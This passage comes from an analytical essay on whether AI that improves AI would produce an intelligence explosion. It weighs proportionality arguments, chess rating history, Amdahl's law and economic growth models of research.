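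McDermott's assumption also counts against Mahoney's argument. If some solutions are much easier to check than to find, an agent may well be able to recognise a better design that it could not have worked out directly.

The theorem is still relevant to the size of the gains. If a search takes twice as long for each additional variable, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. It would be a better problem-solver, but by far less than a factor of a million.

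### From AI+ to AI++

The amplification premise depends on how large such gains are. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that within a certain class of systems, more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his argument, AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+, which is more intelligent than AI₀. If the thesis holds, AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on. With a margin of 10 percent, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

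Chalmers sees three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent. Gains halved in the same way in the earlier toy example, where the self-improving program never got past 1.21 times its original quality.

Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. This version requires only some ability, such as programming, for which gains bring proportionate gains in the power to create systems with the same ability. Other abilities we care about would then have to improve along with it. Reaching human level matters less in this version. Chalmers says the process could, in principle, start with a system far below human level overall if it was good enough at improving itself or designing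 others. By the same reasoning, a system that matched people on average but was poor at design might not start the process.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested that what is true of designing artificial systems may also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. People have been teaching teachers for thousands of years, so the parody is close to the objection from human beings. Chalmers takes it seriously, but he doubts that proportionality holds for teaching, because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not have pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the capacity of the brain must eventually limit the pupils.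 He allows that AI design may differ from teaching in this respect but doesn't show that it does.

Hanson had the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect) and culture keeps developing, so he argued that people would eventually reach AI++ without machines. Chalmers replied that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add only 90 points. He thinks cultural development is more powerful, but sees little reason to expect that within a few centuries it will put us as far above our present level as we are above mice.

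His positive evidence for proportionality is weak. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so we cannot infer anything from it about the fiftieth generation of improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. One could add that nobody can say whether the gap between Turing and other people was small without assuming a scale for design ability.

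### Chess ratings

The computer scientist Ed Felten looked for evidence in the history of computer chess. Writing for Princeton CITP in January 2018, he plotted the Elo ratings of the best programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64 percent of the points in a long match between them. The programs gained about 50 rating points a year, in a remarkably straight line, for more than thirty years. Over the same period, computing power doubled about every 18 months, and Felten says that the algorithms improved at a similar rate. With each doubling of computing power and the accompanying improvement in algorithms, a new program could therefore expect to take about 61 percent of the points against the old one. If designing machines is like playing chess in this respect, more intelligent designers would produce only slightly better successors, and there would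 be no intelligence explosion.

Some readers objected to measuring chess programs by Elo rating. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten concedes that he could have used the exponential of the rating, which predicts the same game results. On that scale, where 400 Elo points conventionally equal a factor of ten, thirty years of steady progress made the programs about 5,600 times stronger. He prefers the ordinary rating because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

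That is a good reason to use Elo for organising tournaments, but it doesn't make a gain from 1,400 to 1,600 the same amount of intelligence as a gain from 3,200 to 3,400. One reader argued that we can only rank players, so any number we attach to the ranks is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess and suggested error rates in image recognition as a more natural scale. Another reader answered that error rates can't fall below zero and fall more slowly once only the hard images remain. Chalmers had already noticed that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he relies on measures that match our intuitions.

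Part of the answer to Felten doesn't depend on the scale. He counts algorithms among the inputs, but the designers of chess programs produce those algorithms. Measured by how little computing a program needs to reach a given rating, the designers' output grew exponentially. An AI that designs AI would affect its own progress through this kind of efficiency as well as through raw skill. Neither this growth nor the straight line in the ratings shows whether the designers' progress would have sped up if the programs had been doing the designing.

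Steady progress, with no acceleration, can also take a program from human level to far above it. A program that equals the world champion and gains 50 rating points a year will be 600 points ahead after twelve years, and should then score about 97 percent against the champion. Twelve years is well within the decades that Chalmers allows.

Felten expected the line to level off soon, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He cites research by Ken Regan suggesting that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600. In early 2018 the program Stockfish was at about 3,400, and AlphaZero may have been at 3,500. A correspondence-chess master who commented on the post was not convinced that the programs were so close to perfection, and suggested testing them on positions with seven pieces or fewer, for which databases already list the perfect moves. Chess probably has a nearer ceiling than AI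 research does, which limits what we can infer from chess in either direction.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad extends the point about chess to other fields, citing a survey by Thompson and colleagues. The survey found that exponential increases in computing power also brought roughly linear gains in performance in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He also compares the 3,500 transistors on a leading chip of 1972 with the 114 billion of 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he doubts anyone will believe.

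He adds that research resembles fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Economists have measured this decline in research productivity in several fields. He thinks it would affect AI researchers too, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them, although he grants that AI might cope better with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master. Physical limits and bottlenecks would slow progress further, and he thinks a claim as extraordinary as sustained explosive growth needs extraordinary evidence.

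Bostrom's model of the intelligence explosion shows how much depends on these assumptions. In the model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into design divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement costs. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence *I* rises, so that it equals 1/*I*. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort of 1 and the system contributes *I*. Then:

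d*I*/d*t* = *a* × (1 + *I*) × *I*

Here *a* is a constant, set so that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. We start at *I* = 1, where the system does as much of the work as the people do. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, since from then on most of the improvement comes from the system itself. These assumptions reproduce the figures given at the beginning, shown in the top row of the table. In the other rows, only the recalcitrance differs, and all three versions start at the same speed.

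| Each further improvement | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| gets easier as intelligence rises (1/*I*) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays equally hard | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| gets harder in proportion (*I*) | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In every version the system improves itself and gets better at doing so, but only the version in the top row leads to an explosion. The first doubling takes between seven and sixteen months, so an observer might have trouble telling the versions apart at that stage.

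Thorstad argues that Bostrom had no good reason to choose the top row. Bostrom supported that choice by suggesting that capacity might double every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence, and that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that further improvement has been getting harder, as in the bottom row.

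Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper. In the version published in 2024, he says that they lack sufficient support, which fits his argument better. His evidence shows that nobody has established proportionality, but it doesn't show how recalcitrant AI research is. The comparisons with Go, weather forecasting and transistors depend on the choice of scale, as Felten's does. Thorstad invites his opponents to name another measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and when he wrote, he thought they had not found a plausible one.

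His case also does little to challenge the extension premise. He accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge, and AI+ might be no further away than that. But he denies that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude.

Chalmers has one more reply, which would work even if proportionality failed. Even if AI could never be much more intelligent than people, it could be faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He says this being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not as far as we are above mice. The example is not quite fair, because the Manhattan Project spent much of its time building factories and separating uranium, which faster thinking would not have reduced to a second. But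 hundreds of geniuses working together can do a lot that one of them can't, and Chalmers's being needs only thoughts that a human could have had.

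## Whom an AI would have to match: one programmer or the whole research community

AI research already employs thousands of people, so an AI only as good as one competent researcher would seem to change very little. If 10,000 people work in the field, the AI would increase the workforce by a hundredth of one percent. This "one more programmer" objection is narrower than the objection from human history. People who raise it accept that researchers improve AI and that an AI could join them, but doubt that one more researcher would make a noticeable difference.

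*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong essay, makes the same point about a much more capable AI, one that matches all the world's AI researchers combined. Such an AI would make discoveries at the same rate as those researchers, and that rate has not been explosive. In the essay's example, the AI arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research. In its first year it adds one year of research to the 80 that went into it, a gain of about 1.3 percent. At that rate its software would take about 55 years to double in quality (the essay gives 58).

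This calculation leaves out the human researchers. If they carried on, as they presumably would, the doubling would take about 32 years. More importantly, the author assumes that an AI with twice as much hardware finds improvements twice as fast, so a hundred times the hardware would cut the 55 years to less than seven months. The slow result therefore holds only if the AI needs all the computers its owners can get just to match the research community. If it needed only one percent of them, the same model would predict very rapid progress.

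### Thresholds from 1951 to 2025

In 1951, fourteen years before his essay on ultraintelligent machines, Good reviewed a book on computing by the physicist Douglas Hartree. *recursive self improvement*, a page of quotations, quotes the review, in which Good wrote that the threshold between a machine that is a man's intellectual inferior and one that is his superior "would probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming". This compares the machine with one person and mentions neither speed nor cost. The remark is plausible only if programming includes working out what the program should do. Within a few years, early compilers were writing machine instructions that human coders used to write, which people called automatic programming, but this did not make the machines intellectually superior to anyone.

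Ray Solomonoff, who spent his career on the mathematics of inductive inference, distinguished between matching one person and matching a whole field. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed a series of milestones, four of which matter here:

- Milestone C is a machine that can "usefully work on the problem of self-improvement".
- Milestone E is a machine with "a general problem solving capacity near that of a human", in the fields its designers chose.
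- Milestone F is a machine with "a capacity near that of the computer science community".
- Milestone G is a machine with many times the capacity of that community.

Solomonoff expected machines to begin useful work on self-improvement a few years before they matched a person, and he did not expect either event to set off an explosion. To get from E to F, he proposed making ten thousand copies of the first machine. Training that machine would be very expensive, but its owners could transfer its memory to the next one at little cost. He thought building the copies would take not much more than ten years, since the price of computing was halving about every four years and the artificial computer scientists would help build more of themselves.

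He also wrote down what would happen next. Let *c* be the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

Under the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper, and under the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so a community of constant size would double *x* every four years. If *R* is 1, which is enough to buy a second community in one year at the starting price, *c* becomes infinite in less than five years. This takes about 11 years if *R* is 0.1 and a little over 21 if *R* is 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes it take less than five times as long.

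Solomonoff didn't believe in an infinite increase, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely, and he counted this as Milestone G. His equations don't require any artificial computer scientist to be better than a human one. They do assume that each researcher contributes as much as the last and that computing never gets harder to improve, and both assumptions are doubtful.

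In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that one large machine would do better than many small ones. Scientists have to explain their ideas to each other in words, but every part of a large machine could have direct access to every other part, so he expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to produce much more than *n* times as much science. Economists usually assume that *n* times as many human researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work, would produce less than *n* times as much.

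#### Hall's community of scientists

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers whether there is a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. One argument he reviews against such a level resembles the objection from human beings: "Humans do not experience runaway positive feedback or exponential self-improvement." Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it, and people may have a similar limit.

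Hall answers that individuals have limits that science as a whole does not seem to share. A single scientist has a slow memory, grows old and gets set in his ways. Even an AI free of the first two problems might settle on a mistaken view and never abandon it. A community contains people with different biases, and sooner or later one of those biases fits the facts, as Alfred Wegener's did when he argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. So Hall concludes that AIs must reach the level of research scientists and that "there must be a community of them" before self-improvement can continue without limit. He expects this requirement to make a takeoff slower than some people imagine.

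However, Hall also thinks that anyone who can build a human-level AI can build one that emulates the scientific community. If so, his two thresholds differ mainly in the price of the extra computers. In 2007 he estimated that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run even one human-level AI. At that price, the "one more programmer" objection is clearly right.

Hall also thinks skill matters. He puts the IQ of a research scientist at about 140 and wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one at 140 or 200 would take off. The evidence for a cutoff at 140 is thin. Hall points out that about one percent of people become scientists or engineers, and he admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. In 2008 he went further and argued that self-improvement needs greater-than-human ability to start. If self-improvement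 were the only way to reach that ability, it could never start, but people can also improve AI systems.

#### The crossover

Bostrom's crossover is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work, and it isn't defined by human-level ability. He introduced it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* cites that book's chapter on the "kinetics" of an intelligence explosion when it discusses speed. A project with 300 researchers reaches the crossover when its AI contributes as much as all 300 combined, and a hobbyist working alone reaches it when her program contributes as much as she does. The project could reach it earlier by dismissing half its staff, even though that would slow its progress.

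Around 1980, Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program meant to discover its own rules of thumb. *Why AI may not foom* considers it possible that Eurisko at some point improved itself about as fast as Lenat improved it. Solomonoff, however, wrote that Lenat had not got the program to devise good rules for itself, and Hall recounts that its progress stalled. If it did reach that crossover, it did so by matching one programmer, and no explosion followed. Reaching the crossover doesn't guarantee an explosion. In Bostrom's model, growth after that point is exponential if further improvement stays equally hard and faster still if it gets easier, but it can be much slower if each improvement is harder than the last.

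#### The superhuman coder

Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". The forecasters who wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027 expected coding to come much earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" by what an AI company could do with it:

- With 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
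- On average, each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- The tasks include programming an experiment, "but not ideation/prioritization", which means thinking of experiments and deciding which to run.

A company with 200 research engineers could run 6,000 such agents, which would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. An AI could write code exactly as well as that engineer and still fall short of this definition by a factor of 900.

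Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long it would take to close that gap. They imagine an AI that can already do a company's real coding projects, but only at the same cost and speed as people, which is roughly the situation in the "one more programmer" objection. Lifland's median estimate for making the AI fast and cheap enough is about seven months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80 percent interval from one month to four years. Jurkovic's median is six months. They base these estimates on how quickly the cost of AI capabilities has fallen, though according to a later note, the whole forecast relies heavily on intuition. If they are roughly right, the objection would be correct about coding when AI first reached that level, but probably not for long.

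### A hundred years in a room

Ted Chiang separates speed from skill in a thought experiment that cowtrix quotes. He imagines a program exactly as capable as an average human programmer, running for a year on a computer a hundred times faster. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but an assigned programming task.

A hundred years of programming by a program that needs no sleep equals about 440 years of ordinary human work, because a person works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year. But a field of 10,000 people does that much in about 16 days. If the program's only task is to advance AI research, and it is no better than the people already doing it, then Chiang is right that one such program is nothing dramatic.

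The program might also spend most of its century waiting for experiments. Suppose it can test an idea only by training a large model, which takes three months on the available computers. At a hundred times normal speed, those three months are 25 years of thinking time. If each experiment depended on the last, the program would get four results in its century. A program working on pure mathematics wouldn't have this problem.

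More time can make up for not having better ideas if the programmer already knows a method that would work, such as checking every chess move to a certain depth. But AI research sometimes requires an idea that nobody has had. Suppose one such idea would greatly improve AI, and that programs differ in their chance of finding it in a year of ordinary work. For simplicity, assume that each year in the room counts as one year of work and that every attempt is independent.

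| Chance of finding the idea per year of work | One program, 100 years of work | 10,000 programs, a million years of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10% | almost 100% |

If an average programmer could never think of the idea, neither speed nor copying would help. Hall suspects some discoveries are like this, since people generally think Newton and Einstein saw things others couldn't have seen in any amount of time. If Deutsch is right that all people are universal explainers, the average programmer belongs in the second row, where one copy almost certainly fails and ten thousand almost certainly succeed.

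The copies also need to share what they find. In the second row, about ten of the 10,000 copies would have had the idea by the end of the year, but the other 9,990 couldn't use it if each worked in isolation. If they shared their findings, every copy could build on the idea as soon as the first one had it.

The third row shows what happens if the copies are as skilled as the best researchers instead of an average programmer. A single copy still fails about nine times in ten, but it is a hundred times as likely to succeed as a less skilled one. Skill matters even more when experiments need a lot of computing power. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as the median employee. If computing power limits research, adding one person who is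 better at choosing experiments would help more than adding ten thousand median employees.

cowtrix objects to comparing an AI to a person in a room in the first place, because people can't attach a second brain to their own. With a hundred times the computing power, engineers could train a larger model instead of running the old one faster. That seems a more sensible use of the computer, but it changes the thought experiment, in which the program's skill stays the same. cowtrix also thinks Chiang makes the task look harder by talking about a person with an IQ of 300 who tries to produce someone with an IQ of 350. Producing someone at 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would cover the same distance, provided that each new person could take the next step.

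### What digital form adds, and what limits it

An AI only as skilled as a person could still work day and night, run faster on a better computer, and pass what it has learned to any number of copies. The last advantage may matter most. Hall points out that people take years to grow up and about another decade to become experts in a field such as AI programming. Every new human expert has to go through all of this, but an AI could be trained once and then copied ten thousand times.

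How quickly these advantages grow depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Hall assumed that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run the same software a thousand times as fast. The AI could then take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. That speedup requires computing power per dollar to double every year. If it doubled only every four years, as Solomonoff assumed, the AI would be less than six times as fast after ten years, and a thousandfold increase would take about forty years.

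Copies of an AI with the same training have the same blind spots, which is the danger Hall saw in relying on one mind. Their owners could train some of them differently, but that would mean training more than once.

Adding a very large number of researchers may speed up progress surprisingly little. The commenter who compared the best and median employees also imagines emulating the thousand best mathematicians, making a billion copies of each and running them all a thousand times faster. He chose pure mathematics because it needs few experiments. He expects progress to be more than a thousand times faster. This is a cautious claim about a trillion mathematicians, since their faster thinking alone could account for a factor of a thousand.

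### Amdahl's law

Another limit applies when AI takes over only part of the work. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup:

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part gets. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 80 for coding and 20 for everything else. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 8 days and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up coding alone can make the project at most 5 times faster.

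| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The top row describes a programmer who spends 5 percent of her time looking through her code. Even a perfect tool for that task would make her only about 5 percent faster. *Why AI may not foom* uses this example to explain why Engelbart's tools achieved so little.

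Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, apply similar reasoning to the superhuman coder. They guess that it would make coding about 100 times faster but progress in AI software only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, this would mean that coding takes up about 81 percent of research time. However, they estimate several effects separately instead of using the formula, and they admit that they don't know the true figure.

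Their next milestone is an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. They estimate that it would make progress 25 times as fast as humans alone. In their forecast, adding the missing parts of the job multiplies the speed by another five, though the AI thinks no faster and has no more copies. Likewise, an AI that is adequate at every part of research could be more useful than one that is brilliant at 80 percent of it. If an AI that matched a person's ability did the entire job ten times as fast, the project in the example would take 10 days, compared with 20 days with perfect coding alone.

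*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that AI probably could not cover the entire job of AI research so soon. Suppose the research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI is little or no better than people at ten of them. At least 1 percent of the work then stays about as slow as before, so progress can be at most about 100 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume speedups of 250 and 2,000 times for their later milestones.

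A commenter answered that an AI better than the best researchers has no such weak spots by definition. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an excerpt from the same discussion, applies this to the superhuman coder too. On its account, the coder has to beat every research engineer at every engineering task, including any that would slow down the others. The original poster accepted that his argument had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But a stricter definition is harder to meet, so his doubt now applies to when such an AI would arrive.

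Amdahl's law also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. One participant compared this with arguing that people couldn't build aircraft within a thousand years because evolution takes millions. People found a way to fly without speeding up evolution. AI researchers might similarly learn more from small, quick experiments and need fewer large ones. The post's author agreed that choosing experiments better could make up for some slow steps, but doubted that discovering algorithms faster would by itself speed up everything that goes into a new model. It is still unclear whether good judgement can replace computing power to that extent.

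### Which threshold each argument needs

Good's 1965 argument requires an AI that surpasses every individual human. Copies of an average programmer would not meet his definition, however many there were, although a large enough group of them might do the same work as an AI that did.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ doesn't require the AI to match any human researcher, because the people who built it can keep extending their method. The "one more programmer" objection applies instead to the claim that AI would take over its own improvement. For that, the AI has to reach Bostrom's crossover, where it does as much useful work on improving itself as everyone else combined.

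AI can begin to speed up research before it matches even one researcher. Planned Obsolescence describes researchers who delegate small tasks to language models, use the time they save to build better models, and then delegate more. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one machine-learning researcher put off coding until it came back. In this account, the feedback starts early but is small at first because, by Amdahl's law, researchers who hand over half of their work can at most double their pace.

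The argument that parity leads to a takeoff requires AI to match the whole research community in total work. Hall and Solomonoff both set this threshold, and an AI can reach it without being better than a good researcher. Whether it does depends on its price. Suppose 10,000 human researchers cost $300,000 a year each, or $3 billion in total, and someone spends another $3 billion a year running AI researchers of the same ability.

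| Cost of one researcher-year of AI work | Researcher-years that $3 billion buys | Compared with the human community |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 100 | 1% |
| $300,000 | 10,000 | equal |
| $3,000 | 1 million | 100 times as much |

The AI is equally skilled in both rows, but the objection holds only in the top one. A hundred times as much work would still produce less than a hundred times as much progress, because a million researchers would often duplicate one another's work and would all need computers for their experiments.

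## When progress produces more researchers: the growth models

A million AI researchers would matter even more if their discoveries allowed us to run two million. For most of history, people's discoveries made it possible to feed more people, who made more discoveries. Economists have modeled this loop, and with one substitution the same equations describe AI researchers who improve AI.

### A million years of population growth

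Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds the loop from two assumptions. The first, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until technology can only just support it, so income per person stays the same. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everybody can use each invention, so doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. Since population grows in step with technology, its growth rate should be proportional to its size.

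This is hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer's figures roughly fit this pattern until the 1960s.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

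Across all 37 of Kremer's observations, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, developed technology faster, as the model predicts.

He mentions three electrical engineers who fitted a similar curve in 1960 and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

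Population growth began to slow soon afterwards. Kremer's explanation is that population can only grow so fast, so once technology improved faster than that, income per person began to rise. Rising income speeds up population growth when people are poor, but at higher incomes people have fewer children, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising them. More output then no longer led to more people, which weakened the loop.

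If Kremer is right, the objection's third premise has to be narrowed, as Roodman's model also implied, to the claim that no explosion happened on the timescale of a takeoff. Kremer's account also suggests that none happened that fast because growth lost its main source of acceleration when extra output stopped producing extra people. That limit need not apply to an AI that its owners can copy.

The data should be treated with care because the estimates before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, with no censuses to check them against. Kremer argues that random errors would hide the pattern instead of creating it. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year will look too fast, and small populations will seem to grow quickly. He thinks bias would be a more serious problem if the people who compiled the figures had a theory like his in mind, but as far as he can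 tell, they expected population to level off after each major invention.

Those answers are reasonable but leave some doubts. When Kremer uses only 11 evenly spaced dates, the estimated effect of population is about twice as large. Recent centuries largely determine the fit because they have by far the largest populations and growth rates, but science, trade and property law also changed in those centuries. Later work isn't always an independent check, since *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) takes its population figures from Kremer.

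Growth since the Second World War is evidence against the alternative explanation, that technology accelerated by itself and population followed. Kremer calculates that, if that were so, technology's growth rate would have to depend so strongly on the level already reached that the doubling of technology since the war would have raised the rate eightfold, and nothing close to that happened.

### Jones's equation

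In a 1995 paper, Charles Jones proposed a more general equation for technological progress:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how fast it rises.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures duplication. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
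- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a team of fixed size raises A by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

Kremer's simple model sets λ at 1 and β at 0. Jones objected that with these values, growth should have sped up after the Second World War as population rose, but productivity growth stayed level or fell.

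Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. If L stays fixed and β is above 0, this rate falls as technology advances. It stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. During a period of steady progress, we can therefore estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in many industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that steady growth, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, has required more and more research. In the best-known case, chips, the eighteenfold increase in research effort that Thorstad uses to argue against the intelligence explosion means that each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halved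 about every ten years.

The same numbers can also be used to estimate λ/β. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes λ/β about 5. Falling research productivity means that a fixed number of researchers can't keep growth steady, but it doesn't rule out acceleration if progress itself supplies more researchers. Transistor counts don't measure intelligence, so this estimate is weak evidence about AI software.

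### Replacing the researchers with programs

Suppose AI reaches parity with a competent human researcher. Let A now stand for the efficiency of its software, meaning how many of these AI researchers a given computer can run, and let C be the computing power they have. The research workforce is then L = C × A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, puts this into Jones's equation:

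Ȧ = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, growth accelerates if the exponent of A is above 1, which requires λ > β. Each improvement increases the number of AI researchers, but they never become better than people.

This condition is stricter than the one for Kremer's loop. In his model, if the share of output that goes to land is a third, population rises with the cube of technology, so growth accelerates whenever 3λ exceeds β. The number of AI researchers rises only in proportion to A, so the AI loop could fail to accelerate even if Kremer is right about the past. The AI loop could also have a different λ and β, since its A measures something else.

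For an example, take λ = 0.5 and suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 32 times as efficient after | About 1,000 times after | About a million times after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour, β = 0.4 | 0.93 | 4.4 years | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| AI labour, β = 0.7 | 1.15 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Fixed human workforce, β = 0.4 | 1.32 | 9.4 years | 47 years | about 800 years |

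In the top row, the doublings get shorter so steadily that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years, at which point the model reaches its limit. The bottom row has the same duplication, difficulty and skill, and differs only in that the workforce doesn't grow.

All three rows start at the same speed, which assumes that the AI workforce is at first as large as the human one. If it were a hundred times larger, progress with λ = 0.5 would start ten times faster. The top row would then reach its limit in about a year and a half, and the middle row would reach a thousandfold gain in about two years, even though each of its doublings takes longer than the last. So progress can be very fast for a while even if λ doesn't exceed β. It may be enough that AI labour is cheap when it first reaches parity.

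### Estimates of the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider an AI that can replace any remote research worker at an AI company. Holding computing power fixed, they argue that automated researchers could soon outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude.

To find out whether progress would then accelerate, they compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, the best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power required for equally good results in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Looking at several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put λ/β above 1. However, efficiency leaves out new abilities, and the number of researchers is only a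 rough measure of effort.

Papers in this field use the letter *r* in two ways. Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent of A, 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. In the top row of the table, for example, λ/β is 1.25 and the exponent is 1.1. Using one paper's estimate of *r* in another's formula would therefore be a mistake.

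Cunningham and colleagues get a value for λ/β of about 1, exactly on the boundary. They assume that research effort roughly triples every year, because the leading laboratories' staff has grown two- to threefold annually and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of 3.3. The efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, also tripled every year in the estimate they use. They list other estimates as well, and these would give different answers:

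| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied λ/β if research effort triples |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

Two of these estimates imply that the loop slows down, and two imply that it speeds up. They disagree partly because AI companies have published little since 2024 about how much computing power their models needed. I would not rely much on a figure of 1.1 or 0.9 when the inputs differ this much.

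### Can labour replace computing power?

The formula L = CA leaves out the computing power that AI researchers constantly use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs. Nearly all the rest went to training that did not directly produce a public model.

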